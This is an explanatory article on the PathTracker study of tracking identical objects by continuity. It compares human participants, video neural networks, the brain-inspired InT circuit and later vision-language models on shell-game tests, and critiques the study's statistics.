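# Tracking objects without recognising them again: the PathTracker study by Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues

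## What is tracking without re-recognition, and how does PathTracker test it?

Object tracking means following one object through a video from the frame in which someone points it out. People do it when they watch one player on a football pitch, and engineers want machines to do it for self-driving cars, robotics, sports and ecology. The most successful tracking programs of 2021 were neural networks that searched each new frame for whatever resembled the object. That year, in *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines*, Linsley, Malik and colleagues studied what happens when resemblance doesn't help because everything that moves looks the same. In their test, PathTracker, a person or a network must decide whether one dot among identical dots reaches a goal. People did well. The leading video networks did nearly as well as people on some of the short videos but worse on the longer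 ones. InT (Index-and-Track), a network the group modelled on brain circuits, matched people on every version.

Thomas Serre, one of the study's two senior researchers, is a professor of computer science and of cognitive and psychological sciences at Brown University. Drew Linsley worked with him as a postdoctoral researcher and is now an assistant professor (research) there.

### Two ways to follow an object

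A red ball rolling among blue balls is easy to follow. An observer who knows the ball is red can look away for ten seconds and then find it at once, without remembering where it was. Linsley and colleagues use the term re-recognition for finding the target again in each frame by its appearance.

An observer can't pick out one fly in a swarm by its appearance, because the flies all look alike. Only its past positions set it apart. It was slightly to the left a moment ago, and slightly further left before that. To follow it, the observer has to stay with its smooth path through space and time, which is called tracking by continuity. This works whatever the object looks like, but an observer who loses the fly for a second may not be able to find it again. Outside the laboratory, observers usually combine recognition and continuity, because most objects both look distinctive and move smoothly.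 To test whether an observer can track by continuity alone, an experimenter has to make the objects impossible to tell apart by appearance.

Psychologists tested this kind of tracking in people long before anyone tested it in neural networks. In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed seven students ten identical plus signs, of which between one and five flashed for ten seconds. After the flashing stopped, all ten signs began to move, and the students had to follow the ones that had flashed while keeping their eyes on a square in the centre. At least three seconds later, one of the signs briefly turned into a solid square, and the students had to press a key if it was one of their targets. With five targets to follow, they responded correctly 85.6% of the time. When the sign changed, nothing on the screen distinguished the targets from the other signs, so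 the students must have kept track of each target's identity over time.

They could still have done this by switching their attention quickly from one target to the next and noting each position in turn. Pylyshyn and Storm ran a second experiment with faster motion, four targets and four distractors (objects that an observer might mistake for a target). They calculated from the animations that this strategy could score about 40%, but their participants scored 87%. They proposed that early vision has a small stock of indexes, pointers that stay attached to moving objects without recording what those objects look like. The name Index-and-Track uses the same word. Holcombe (2023) points out in *Attending to Moving Objects* that the number of objects people can follow varies with the display, so five is not a fixed limit.

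PathTracker builds on these experiments but changes the motion in two ways. In their 1988 displays, Pylyshyn and Storm kept objects at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart, so that it was always clear which was which. They also changed each object's speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds or less, which made its current heading a poor guide to where it would be later. In PathTracker the dots do run into one another, which can make it unclear which is which. But their paths are smooth, so the observer can use a dot's heading to help follow it through a collision.

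### Why video networks might lack the second way

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. The PathTracker study involves three families of network, which differ mainly in how they handle time.

A 3D convolutional network treats a video as a block with width, height and duration, and slides small learned filters through it. One filter might respond to an edge that shifts to the right over three frames. Each filter covers only a few pixels and frames, but the network stacks filters in layers, and later layers cover longer stretches of the video by combining the outputs of earlier ones.

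A recurrent network processes the video one frame at a time and carries an internal state forward. Anything it retains from frame 5 at frame 30 has passed through that state, so the state is a natural place to store the target's last position, though training may not produce such a memory.

A transformer compares all parts of its input with one another. Learned attention weights determine how much each part affects the processing of every other part, so information from the first frame can reach the last without passing through the frames between. Linsley and colleagues tested a video transformer called TimeSformer. The version they report in the main paper compares parts first across time and then across space, which saves a great deal of computation.

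Video models may depend on appearance because of how they are trained, though nothing in these designs limits them to it. Developers usually pre-train a network to name the objects in a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly ImageNet, and then train it on video, starting from the weights it has already learned. The best TimeSformer results came from a network pre-trained this way, and the leading object trackers also used components trained on labelled photographs. Photographs contain no motion, so a network learns from them how things look. Linsley and colleagues argue that the success of this approach had left it unclear whether video models could learn a task in which appearance is useless.

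### The test

A PathTracker video is 32 by 32 pixels. It shows a red marker and a blue marker, fixed at random positions, and several identical green dots that move. One dot, the target, starts inside the red marker. After watching the video, the observer says whether the target ended inside the blue marker. If the target ends elsewhere, another dot, called a distractor, ends inside the blue marker instead. Because the blue marker always contains a dot at the end, observers can't find the answer just by checking whether it is occupied.

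Between consecutive frames, a dot's coordinates change by no more than 2 pixels and its direction by less than 20 degrees, so the dots meander without jumping or doubling back sharply. At top speed, a dot could cross the whole picture in about 16 frames. The start marker, the goal marker and the dots each have a separate colour channel, which makes them as easy to tell apart as possible. Linsley and colleagues wanted the display to be visually simple so that the difficulty would lie in keeping track of which dot is which.

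Linsley, Serre and colleagues made versions of PathTracker with 1, 14 or 25 distractors and 32 or 64 frames. For a later experiment, they added 128-frame videos with 14 distractors.

The simplest version, with one distractor and 32 frames, shows the problem. Suppose the target leaves the red marker on the left and drifts to the right, while the distractor drifts down from the top. About halfway through, the dots reach a crossing, where they occupy the same place for a frame or two and the picture shows only one dot. Then two dots emerge, one heading right and one heading down, and at the end one of them is in the blue marker.

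An observer who relies on re-recognition takes an image of the target from the first frame and searches later frames for a match. With one distractor, there are two perfect matches both before and after the crossing, and with 14 distractors there are 15. On the study's project page, Linsley and colleagues give this as the reason why trackers that look for the target anew in every frame struggle here.

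Position is more useful until the target crosses another dot. Since no dot moves more than 2 pixels at a time, an observer can usually pick whichever dot is nearest to the target's last position. This rule fails at the crossing because both dots are equally near. The observer then needs information from several frames earlier. If the target was travelling right, it cannot have turned sharply, so the dot now travelling right is probably the target. To work this out, the observer must remember the path or project it forward. Even a perfect observer may sometimes fail, because when two dots merge while heading in nearly the same direction, either of the dots that emerge could be the target within the limits on speed and turning.

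The target is more likely to cross a distractor when there are more distractors or the video is longer. In the three example videos that illustrate the paper, the target crosses a distractor once (1 distractor, 32 frames), twice (14 distractors, 32 frames) and three times (14 distractors, 64 frames). The chance of a mistake grows with each crossing. An observer who resolves each one correctly 90% of the time will get through three without a mistake only about 73% of the time. In a longer video, the observer also has to remember which dot is the target for longer, even if nothing crosses it. Linsley and colleagues name both factors, but their design does not separate them, so a drop in accuracy between 32 and 64 frames could be due to the crossings, the memory load or both. They also kept the speed of the dots within the same limits throughout, and Linsley, Malik and colleagues, in *Supplementary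 Information*, list the small number of versions among the study's limitations.

PathTracker builds on Pathfinder, a task that Linsley, Serre and others introduced in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated-recurrent units* (2018). In the version that *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes, the task is to decide whether a path connects two marked points in a still image of dashed lines. People find this easy, but many deep networks had trouble with it up to 2021. PathTracker applies the same idea to paths in a video instead of curves in a picture.

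### How well people do

To test whether people can do the task, Linsley and colleagues recruited 180 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each of them $8 for about 25 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to 32-frame or 64-frame videos. Participants first completed 8 practice videos with 14 distractors and were told after each one whether their answer was right. They then completed 72 test videos with 1, 14 or 25 distractors and no feedback. The videos were enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels and played at ten frames per second, with the first frame held for an extra second so people could find the red marker. A 32-frame video lasted about 4 seconds and a 64-frame video about 8. Participants answered with the left and right arrow keys.

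No two participants saw the same videos. This let the researchers sample the task widely, but they could not compare different people's answers to the same video, so they ran further experiments to make that comparison.

People scored above chance (50%) in all six conditions (p < 0.001). The researchers tested this by shuffling the correct answers 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled score was higher than the real one. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose on the 64-frame videos (t = −2.74, p < 0.01), but the researchers found no such trend on the 32-frame videos. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two lengths.

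Linsley and colleagues conclude that people can solve PathTracker and that distractors and video length both make it harder. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes a little beyond the human data, which show no overall effect of length, only that extra distractors worsened performance in the longer videos. These participants could still comfortably solve 8-second videos, so a network's failure on them would be informative.

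One weakness of the human benchmark is that it excludes participants who did badly in practice. The researchers dropped them because some Mechanical Turk workers do not pay attention or do not understand the instructions, which makes the data noisy. They removed anyone whose practice score was at least two median absolute deviations below the median (the median absolute deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the median). According to Linsley and colleagues, the cut-off was about 40% correct in each experiment and removed 74 of the 180 participants, leaving 106. The rule used only practice scores, so it did not select people by their results on the test itself. But the benchmark describes only people who had learned the task within eight tries, so it is probably higher than the average for everyone who took part.

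The stated cut-off is also hard to reconcile with the number of participants removed, based on a calculation that is not in the paper. With eight practice videos, a score below 40% means three or fewer correct. A person pressing keys at random has a 93/256 chance of scoring that low, or about 36%, so the rule would have removed about 65 of the 180 participants if all of them had been guessing. If a good share of them understood the task from the start, it should have removed far fewer. It removed 74, although the people who remained went on to score reliably above chance. Perhaps many participants mixed up the two arrow keys during practice, or perhaps the effective cut-off was higher than the stated one. A rule that also removed people with four correct would catch about 64% of pure guessers. The supplement does not give enough detail to tell whether either explanation is right.

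None of this casts much doubt on the basic finding that people can follow one object among identical ones. Pylyshyn and Storm had already shown this under stricter laboratory conditions. In FeatureTracker, a later test that the group introduced in *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (2024), people were also highly accurate at following objects that changed colour, shape or both as they moved. But the loss of two fifths of the participants may have affected the standard set for the networks. Linsley and colleagues judge each network by whether its accuracy reaches the 95% confidence interval around human accuracy, and that interval might have been lower if more participants had been kept in.

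## Do video models fail because they rely on appearance?

Linsley and colleagues compared people with many of the standard video models of 2021. Most were 3D convolutional networks, such as R3D. Some of these started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet. The researchers also tested the TimeSformer from both starting points, and a recurrent network called a Conv-GRU. Finally, they included a hand-tuned tracking algorithm called SORT. It received the coordinates of every dot in each frame and linked them into tracks with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its motion so far.

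### The 2021 results

The researchers trained each network on 20,000 videos with 14 distractors and then tested it on videos of the same length with 1, 14 or 25 distractors. They did this separately for 32-frame and 64-frame videos.

Linsley and colleagues limited the training set to 20,000 videos because such a simple task might become too easy with more. They chose this number by training another convolutional network, I3D, on sets of different sizes and finding where extra videos began to add little accuracy. They took this as a sign that I3D had found a workable strategy. But they ran this check only on 32-frame videos with 14 distractors, so 20,000 videos may be too few for the 64-frame task. When the group later trained convolutional networks on 100,000 videos of a related tracking task, the networks succeeded.

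For each model, the researchers reported the best of several runs, without error bars. They also used the 14-distractor test videos to decide when to stop training and which weights to keep. Both choices tend to raise the scores, including InT's. This makes small differences between networks hard to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the finding that most networks fell short of people.

With 32 frames and 14 distractors, nearly all the convolutional networks and the ImageNet-trained TimeSformer reached the 95% confidence interval around human accuracy. With 25 distractors, none did. Relative to people, the networks also did worse with one distractor than with 14. The TimeSformer trained from random weights scored above chance but below the standard convolutional networks, and the Conv-GRU scored at chance. SORT beat every other model with one distractor but fell well below people with 14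 or 25. At 64 frames, accuracy dropped sharply across the models, and only InT kept up with people.

A smaller follow-up gives some reason for caution about individual scores. On 32-frame videos that people also watched, R3D scored 100% with 1 distractor, 75% with 14 and 87.5% with 25. The TimeSformer scored 79%, 83% and 83%. R3D did worst with 14 distractors, the number it had trained on, which is the opposite of the main result. All the model scores are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 videos, and a single video would shift a score by about four points.

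Malik, Linsley and colleagues (2021) report more detailed results for I3D in *The Challenge of Appearance-Free Object Tracking with Feedforward Neural Networks*. They used an earlier form of PathTracker with white dots and trained a separate network for each version, so each network was tested with the number of distractors it had been trained on. They also varied the speed of the dots. The table shows the best accuracy they found for each version, in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

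| Distractors | 32 frames | 32 frames, double speed | 64 frames | 32 frames, quadruple speed | 128 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| 6 | 86.9 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 15 | 83.6 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| 26 | 81.0 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 51.1 | 56.1 |

Doubling the dots' speed lowered I3D's accuracy by almost the same amount as doubling the number of frames, and both changes make the dots travel twice as far. This suggests that I3D's accuracy depended more on how far the target travelled than on the number of frames. The comparison isn't perfect, because faster dots also move further between frames, which makes them harder to match. I3D also scored only 58% on 128-frame videos with a single distractor, so crowding can't fully explain its errors.

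Malik and colleagues tried making the network four times wider or four times narrower, and putting the markers and dots in separate colour channels. They also gave it optic flow, an estimate of the direction and speed of motion at each point in the picture. None of these changes made it perform well on the harder versions.

### What these failures can show

The PathTracker experiment can't show that the networks failed because they rely on appearance, even though developers usually train video models on photographs first, which might encourage such reliance. A model that relies on an appearance cue should do well when the cue is present and badly when it is missing. PathTracker never contains such a cue, in training or in testing, so it doesn't allow that comparison. A failure shows that a network did not learn to track by motion from these videos, but not why.

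The TimeSformer did worse on PathTracker when it started from random weights than when it was pre-trained on photographs, which counts against the appearance explanation. If pre-training had made the network too dependent on how things look, the version without it should have done better. The result doesn't prove that knowledge of appearance is useful for PathTracker, since pre-training may simply have made the network easier to train.

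Motion information alone was not enough. R3D did worse with optic flow than with the ordinary videos, and SORT, which used only positions, failed when there were many dots to mix up. Optic flow can show that something at a given point is moving to the right, but not whether it is the dot that started in the red marker. A network has to determine that by linking many small movements.

Linsley and colleagues also point out that the networks they tested had no built-in bias towards working memory, which is closer to what the task requires. But recurrence alone was not enough, since the Conv-GRU still scored at chance.

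### Tests with and without visual cues

Liu and Lee (March 2026) provided more direct evidence in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* They studied vision-language models, which take in pictures or video along with text and answer in words. In a shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles the cups, and the viewer has to say which one the ball is under.

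Liu and Lee first looked at the Perception Test, a collection of real videos with questions. Its test set includes 189 clips of cup games. In some of them the cups looked different from one another or were transparent, and two clips ended with someone lifting the cups. A model could answer these without following the cups. Liu and Lee removed such clips, which left 107, of which 65 showed exactly three cups and at least one swap. They report that Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, scored 80% on the full dataset, 36% on the 107 clips and 31% on the 65. Guessing among three cups gives 33%.

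The 31% represents 20 correct answers out of 65, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 42%. The 80% is harder to interpret, because it can't be the score on the 189 cup games if each clip counts once. Gemini-3-Pro got 39 of the 107 filtered clips right, so even a perfect score on the other 82 would give it only 64% overall. The 80% presumably covers other questions too. The filtering also removed clips in which nobody moved the cups, so the drop from 80% to 31% doesn't measure the effect of appearance cues alone.

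Liu and Lee's test, VET-Bench, allows a cleaner comparison. It has 100 synthetic videos of about 12 seconds, half with cups and half with face-down playing cards. Each has three identical objects and five swaps, and the answer can't be worked out from any single frame. All 16 off-the-shelf models scored close to chance. When Liu and Lee made versions with no swaps, most models scored almost perfectly, because the opening frames show where the ball is. A single swap lowered accuracy substantially. The models could evidently find the ball and understand the question, but they couldn't keep track of the cup once it moved.

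In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail because they see too few frames. Some models sample only one frame per second, which gives them just two frames of each swap. If one of those frames catches the cups exactly halfway, it is unclear which cup came from which side. The researchers gave two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL larger pictures at 16 frames per second, but the models still scored only 24% and 30% on the cup videos.

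Yang and colleagues also paired Qwen3-VL with a separate tracking program. Qwen3-VL identified which cup held the ball just after someone hid it, and the program followed that cup to the end. The combined system answered every VET-Bench question correctly, although Qwen3-VL alone had scored near chance. So the model could identify the right cup at the start, but failed because it could not keep track of it. When the researchers gave the smaller version both the tracker's findings and the video, its score on the cup videos fell from 100% to 38%.

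### Models that write out their steps

Some of the models that failed in March 2026 tried to follow the cups. Gemini-3-Pro wrote a list of swaps and updated the ball's position correctly after each one. But the list often included swaps that had not happened, and one wrong entry usually makes the final answer wrong.

Molmo2, an open model whose developers had trained it to track objects, scored near chance on VET-Bench when asked directly where the ball was. Liu and Lee then fine-tuned it on 300 examples to write out the object's coordinates every half second before answering, and its score rose to 91%. The examples contained only text, with made-up paths, so they could not have taught the model anything new about seeing motion. Molmo2 must already have been able to follow an identical-looking cup through these videos, but it did not use that ability when it answered directly.

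Despite this success, when Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the 65 real clips, it scored 38.5%, not far above guessing.

Newer commercial models have since beaten the March scores, so it is no longer true that vision-language models in general fail at this task. Yang and colleagues reported in October 2026 that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 94% on the cup videos and 96% on the cards, and that GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both. On the 65 real clips, GPT-5.5 scored 72% and GPT-6.1 scored 91%. On the larger set of 107 clips, GPT-6.1 scored 92.5% on the original videos and 91% when the researchers flipped them left to right, so it had probably not memorised the answers. The open models tested, from eight families, still scored near chance when they answered without help.

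Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in one of these newer models, GPT-6 Sol. It scored 30% on the cup videos and 26% on the cards when it had to answer at once. When it could first work through the swaps one at a time in text, it scored 84% and 92%. The cups looked just as alike in both conditions, so a reliance on appearance can't explain the difference. Even with reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 96% on cup videos with five swaps to 34% on videos with 16.

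Cohen and Mooney reached a similar conclusion in *MET-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of a changing situation in chess, a shell game and Minecraft. The models did much worse when the changes came as pictures than when they came as text. They often identified each picture correctly but failed to update the overall situation. The shell game shows each swap as a still image, so the models struggled to update the situation even with no motion to follow.

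### Is there a limit built into transformers?

Liu and Lee offer a mathematical reason why a transformer might need to write out its steps. They consider a video of k identical objects in which no object moves further than a distance d between frames, and any two objects are always more than 2d apart. Only one object in the next frame can then be within d of a given object's last position, so it is always clear which object is which. The problem is to decide whether all the objects return to their original order.

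Each pair of consecutive frames gives a permutation, a record of which place each object moved to. Combining all the permutations in order gives the answer. A computer can combine them one at a time, or it can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Pairing takes six rounds for 64 permutations and seven for 128. Because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the video's length, the problem belongs to NC1, the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a depth that grows logarithmically with the size of the input.

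The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NC1. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this is true of deciding whether a list of swaps returns five objects to their original order. Liu and Lee show how to turn any such list into a video in which one object passes above the other at each swap, so any program that can track the objects can also solve Barrington's problem. Since tracking five or more identical objects is also in NC1, it is NC1-complete.

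A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can carry out only a fixed number of successive steps, however long the video is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed earlier that anything such a transformer computes can also be computed by constant-depth circuits whose gates can compute the majority of any number of inputs. The class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC0. If TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, as complexity theorists widely conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the tracking problem in a single pass for videos of every length. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because the model makes another pass for each word and can build on what it has already written.

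The theorem doesn't explain the poor scores on VET-Bench, which has only three objects. Liu and Lee note that their result holds for five or more objects, and that smaller numbers may allow shortcuts. With two cups, for instance, a model only needs to compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a constant-depth circuit can do. Yet the models Liu and Lee tested did no better than chance with two cups, and lost much of their accuracy after one swap.

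The theorem doesn't explain the PathTracker results either. With 14 distractors there are enough dots, but the videos have a fixed length of 32 or 64 frames, and the theorem sets no limit on what a network can do at any particular length. PathTracker's dots also overlap, while the theorem requires objects to stay more than 2d apart, so it doesn't cover the ambiguity that arises when dots cross. PathTracker requires tracking only one dot, but this difference matters less. Barrington's construction produces lists of swaps that either restore the original order or move all five objects, so following any one object is enough to solve the puzzle.

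The theorem clearly does not cover two of the 2021 failures. I3D had trouble with long videos that contained only two dots. The Conv-GRU also failed, and it is a recurrent network, so it can carry out more successive steps as the video gets longer.

Still, limited depth can cause failures in practice. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on shell games and looked for the first layer where they could read off the ball's position. That layer moved about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps none were left. The fine-tuned model scored 100% on VET-Bench but 37% on cup videos with 16 swaps.

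They then made the attention layers recurrent. Normally, a layer retrieves its inputs from earlier frames. In the new version, it retrieves its outputs from those frames, so each new output can build on the last. With the same training data, this model scored 91% on the 16-swap videos, although the cup videos it had trained on had at most eight swaps.

This is better evidence of what was missing than PathTracker provides, because the two models differed mainly in whether they had this form of recurrence. But training also mattered. Ye and colleagues required both models to give the ball's position after every two frames during training. Without this requirement, the recurrent model scored only 36% on VET-Bench. Another recurrent design, which passed a few memory tokens from one group of frames to the next, scored 36% even with it. Like the Conv-GRU in 2021, this design had a memory but did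 not learn to use it for tracking.

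## How does the InT circuit work, and does it track as people do?

InT is a recurrent network, like the Conv-GRU that scored at chance on PathTracker. Linsley and colleagues gave both networks the same input layer and the same readout, so InT's advantage must come from the recurrent circuit between them.

### One frame through the circuit

The circuit keeps two memories, an inhibitory unit i and an excitatory unit e. Each holds 32 numbers, called features, for every position in the 32-by-32 picture. At each frame t, the circuit updates both:

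iₜ = (1 − g) iₜ₋₁ + g [zₜ − (γ iₜ aₜ + β) mₜ]₊

eₜ = (1 − h) eₜ₋₁ + h [iₜ + (ν iₜ + μ) nₜ]₊

The input z describes the current frame. At each position, the circuit mixes the three colour channels (start marker, goal marker and dots) into 32 features. The brackets with a plus sign stand for softplus, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small positive ones. Softplus keeps i and e above zero, like the firing rates of neurons.

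Before updating i, the circuit computes the attention unit a from the excitatory memory left by the previous frame:

aₜ = σ(Wₐ ∗ eₜ₋₁)

Wₐ is a set of learned weights that mixes the features at one position. The asterisk stands for convolution, which applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. The sigmoid function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the circuit attends strongly to that position. The group wrote out the two remaining terms in *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony*:

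mₜ = Wₑᵢ ∗ (eₜ₋₁ ⊙ aₜ)

nₜ = Wᵢₑ ∗ iₜ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two maps position by position, so m carries mainly the attended part of the memory. Wₑᵢ and Wᵢₑ each cover 5 by 5 positions, so they reach two pixels in every direction, which is as far as a dot can move between frames.

The first equation takes some of this remembered activity away from the input. β sets how much the circuit subtracts, and γ sets a second effect that works like division. To see why, suppose β is zero and i has settled to a steady value. Then i is roughly z − γiam, which rearranges to z / (1 + γam). If z is 6 and γam is 2, i is 2. (As printed, the equation has iₜ on both sides. A program that steps through the frames would presumably use the previous value on the right.)

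The second equation passes i on to e and boosts it with activity from neighbouring positions. μ controls an additive boost, and ν controls a boost that is multiplied by i. Training sets γ, β, ν and μ separately for each feature.

The gates g and h set how much of each memory the circuit keeps. When g is near 0, i stays almost as it was, and when g is near 1, new activity replaces it. The circuit computes g from i and z, and h from e and i, so a memory can last in one part of the picture while it changes quickly in another. The later paper reverses this convention, so a high g keeps the old value. Its circuit also feeds z into a.

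When a dot moves, z encodes its new position while e still encodes the old one. Linsley and colleagues point out that the attention unit can therefore reflect the dot's motion. But the equations don't force the circuit to follow one particular dot, so the weights that make it do so must be learned in training. The circuit has only about 57,000 weights, judging by the sizes of the kernels.

After the last frame, the readout combines the features of e into one map and pairs it with a map of the goal marker. It then applies a 5-by-5 kernel to the pair and averages the result over the whole picture to give the answer. Linsley and colleagues designed this kernel to detect overlap between the marker and the dot, but the readout they describe can't do this, because it only computes weighted sums and averages. Apart from edge effects, its result depends only on the total activity in each map. If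 the description is complete, the recurrent circuit itself must register that the target has reached the goal. It has the information to do so because z includes the goal marker in every frame.

### Where the parts come from

Linsley and colleagues base InT on four findings about brains. The first is that neurons can detect motion by combining opposing signals with a delay between them. The researchers cite studies of the wiring in the fruit fly's visual system and in the retina, and a 1985 model of motion perception by Adelson and Bergen. In InT, i and e play the opposing roles, and the gates provide the delay.

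The second is that groups of neurons can hold information by exciting one another, as in Wong and Wang's 2006 model of decision-making, and this is the basis for the lasting states of i and e. The third concerns gating and the inhibition of inhibitory neurons, which researchers have linked to working memory and attention. It led to g, h and a. The fourth is gain control, in which neurons scale their responses to the activity around them. It corresponds to the division in the first equation. Mingolla and Serre had each worked on earlier models of this kind.

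The sources cited for gating include a non-biological one, the long short-term memory network, which is a 1997 engineering design. The studies support each ingredient separately, but no one had shown that a brain combines them in this way. Linsley and colleagues present the circuit as a prediction for neuroscientists to test. They left for later work whether its trained weights detect motion as Adelson and Bergen proposed.

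### Comparing answers video by video

Two observers can both score 80% but fail on different videos, so InT could match people's accuracy without tracking as they do. To compare answers on individual videos, Linsley and colleagues recruited 90 new participants. Each person practised on 8 videos with 14 distractors and 64 frames, then judged 72 videos from one of three sets: 14 distractors and 64 frames, 25 distractors and 64 frames, or 14 distractors and 128 frames. Everyone assigned to the same set saw the same videos, unlike in the 180-person benchmark.

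InT was trained only on videos with 14 distractors and 64 frames. Its accuracy fell within the 95% confidence interval for human accuracy on all three sets, including the one with videos twice as long as the training videos.

The researchers then measured agreement in two ways. The first, decision correlation, is Pearson's correlation between a model's answers and people's average answers. Its weakness is that any two accurate observers' answers will correlate because both tend to be right.

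Error consistency corrects for this. It uses Cohen's kappa, which *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image-recognition models, defines as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of videos on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each observer is right on 80% of videos. By chance, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so pₑ is 68%. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 videos, they would both be wrong on 12, compared with 4 expected by chance. In *LAION-C*, kappas between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

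Linsley and colleagues report that InT's errors were "extremely consistent" with people's on all three tests, and conclude that people and InT "rely on similar strategies". The first version of the paper included the same sentence, but also a more cautious figure caption, in which they wrote that the match "raises the possibility" of a similar strategy. They dropped the cautious wording from the final version.

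Kappa is also a noisy measure when there are few trials. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that kappa isn't stable enough to tell one model from another. For the two observers in the example, 72 videos would give a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.24 to 0.76.

Differences in accuracy also affect kappa, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) points out. If one observer scores 80% and the other 95%, kappa can't exceed about 0.35, even if the better observer fails only on videos the other also gets wrong. A less accurate model can therefore look less human just because it makes more mistakes.

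### The 32-frame comparison

The models in the 90-person comparison were all versions of InT. To see how other networks compared, Linsley and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 30 participants and 32-frame videos, which R3D and the TimeSformer could also handle fairly well. People scored 92% with 1 distractor, 96% with 14 and 100% with 25.

With 14 distractors, the TimeSformer was more accurate than InT (83% against 79%), but its answers correlated less with people's (0.68 against 0.76). InT was the only model whose correlation with people was, on all three sets, within the range found between groups of people. R3D's correlation was within that range only with one distractor. Linsley and colleagues take this as evidence that R3D and the TimeSformer make their decisions differently from people.

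The last column of the table gives a rough estimate, based only on accuracy, of the correlation between each model's answers and the correct ones. It isn't in the paper. If each answer is correct for half the videos and a model errs equally often on both kinds, the correlation is 2p − 1, where p is the model's accuracy.

| Distractors | Model | Accuracy | Correlation with people | Estimate from accuracy alone |
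|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | InT | 95.8% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 1 | R3D | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | TimeSformer | 79.2% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 14 | InT | 79.2% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 14 | R3D | 75.0% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 14 | TimeSformer | 83.3% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 25 | InT | 95.8% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 25 | R3D | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 25 | TimeSformer | 83.3% | 0.69 | 0.67 |

With 1 or 25 distractors, accuracy accounts for nearly all of the correlation, because people were almost always right and so a model that was usually right agreed with them. Only the 14-distractor set suggests that InT's errors or uncertainty matched people's, and R3D also exceeded its estimate there, by a smaller margin.

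Judging by the models' scores, that set probably had 24 videos, a third of the 72 that each participant judged. If so, the TimeSformer beat InT by one video, and the 95% intervals for the two correlations would overlap heavily (roughly 0.51 to 0.89 for InT and 0.38 to 0.85 for the TimeSformer). The comparison is therefore weak evidence that InT is more like people than the TimeSformer is.

### What the circuit learned

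Linsley and colleagues considered two ways InT might solve PathTracker. It could follow the target alone and use the target's momentum to tell the dots apart after a crossing. Or it could follow every dot that crosses the target and check whether any of them reaches the goal.

The researchers mapped where InT's attention was more than one standard deviation above its average. Attention followed the target until it crossed a distractor, then split and followed both dots. They concluded that InT had learned to follow more than one object at once, and compared this to the limited number of objects that people can follow at the same time.

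An observer using this strategy should wrongly answer yes when the target and a distractor cross and the distractor ends at the goal, because it accepts either dot. With only one distractor, this should happen in every "no" video that contains a crossing. Yet InT scored 96% on the one-distractor videos. Either few of those videos contained such a crossing, or the circuit kept some information about which dot was the target that the attention maps don't show.

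The researchers also trained versions of InT with parts removed. Some lacked one or more of the four operations (subtraction, division, addition and multiplication), and one had no attention units. Another replaced softplus with a function that allows negative values, which removed the distinction between excitation and inhibition. Some of these versions slightly outperformed the full circuit on videos like those in training, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 25 distractors, and especially on the 128-frame videos. The full circuit therefore seems to matter more for performance on harder versions of the task than for learning it.

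In the version without separate excitation and inhibition, which came closest to the full circuit, attention spread widely over the picture. Raising the threshold to as much as four standard deviations didn't reveal a clear track. This fits the idea that selective attention helps on the harder videos, though removing the separation may have harmed the circuit in other ways too.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether InT needs to attend to several objects. The usual sigmoid sets attention independently at each position, so attention can be high in many places at once. They replaced it with a softmax, which makes the attention values for each feature add up to 1 across the picture, so more attention to one dot means less for the others. This version did worse than the convolutional networks and the TimeSformer.

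The result is hard to interpret, because the softmax also makes attention much weaker overall. If attention were spread evenly over 1,024 positions, each value would be about 0.001, whereas a sigmoid can be close to 1 everywhere. The circuit may therefore have failed because too little of its memory reached the inhibitory unit. The softmax also doesn't strictly prevent attention to several objects, since each of the 32 features could favour a different dot.

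### Do shared errors mean a shared strategy?

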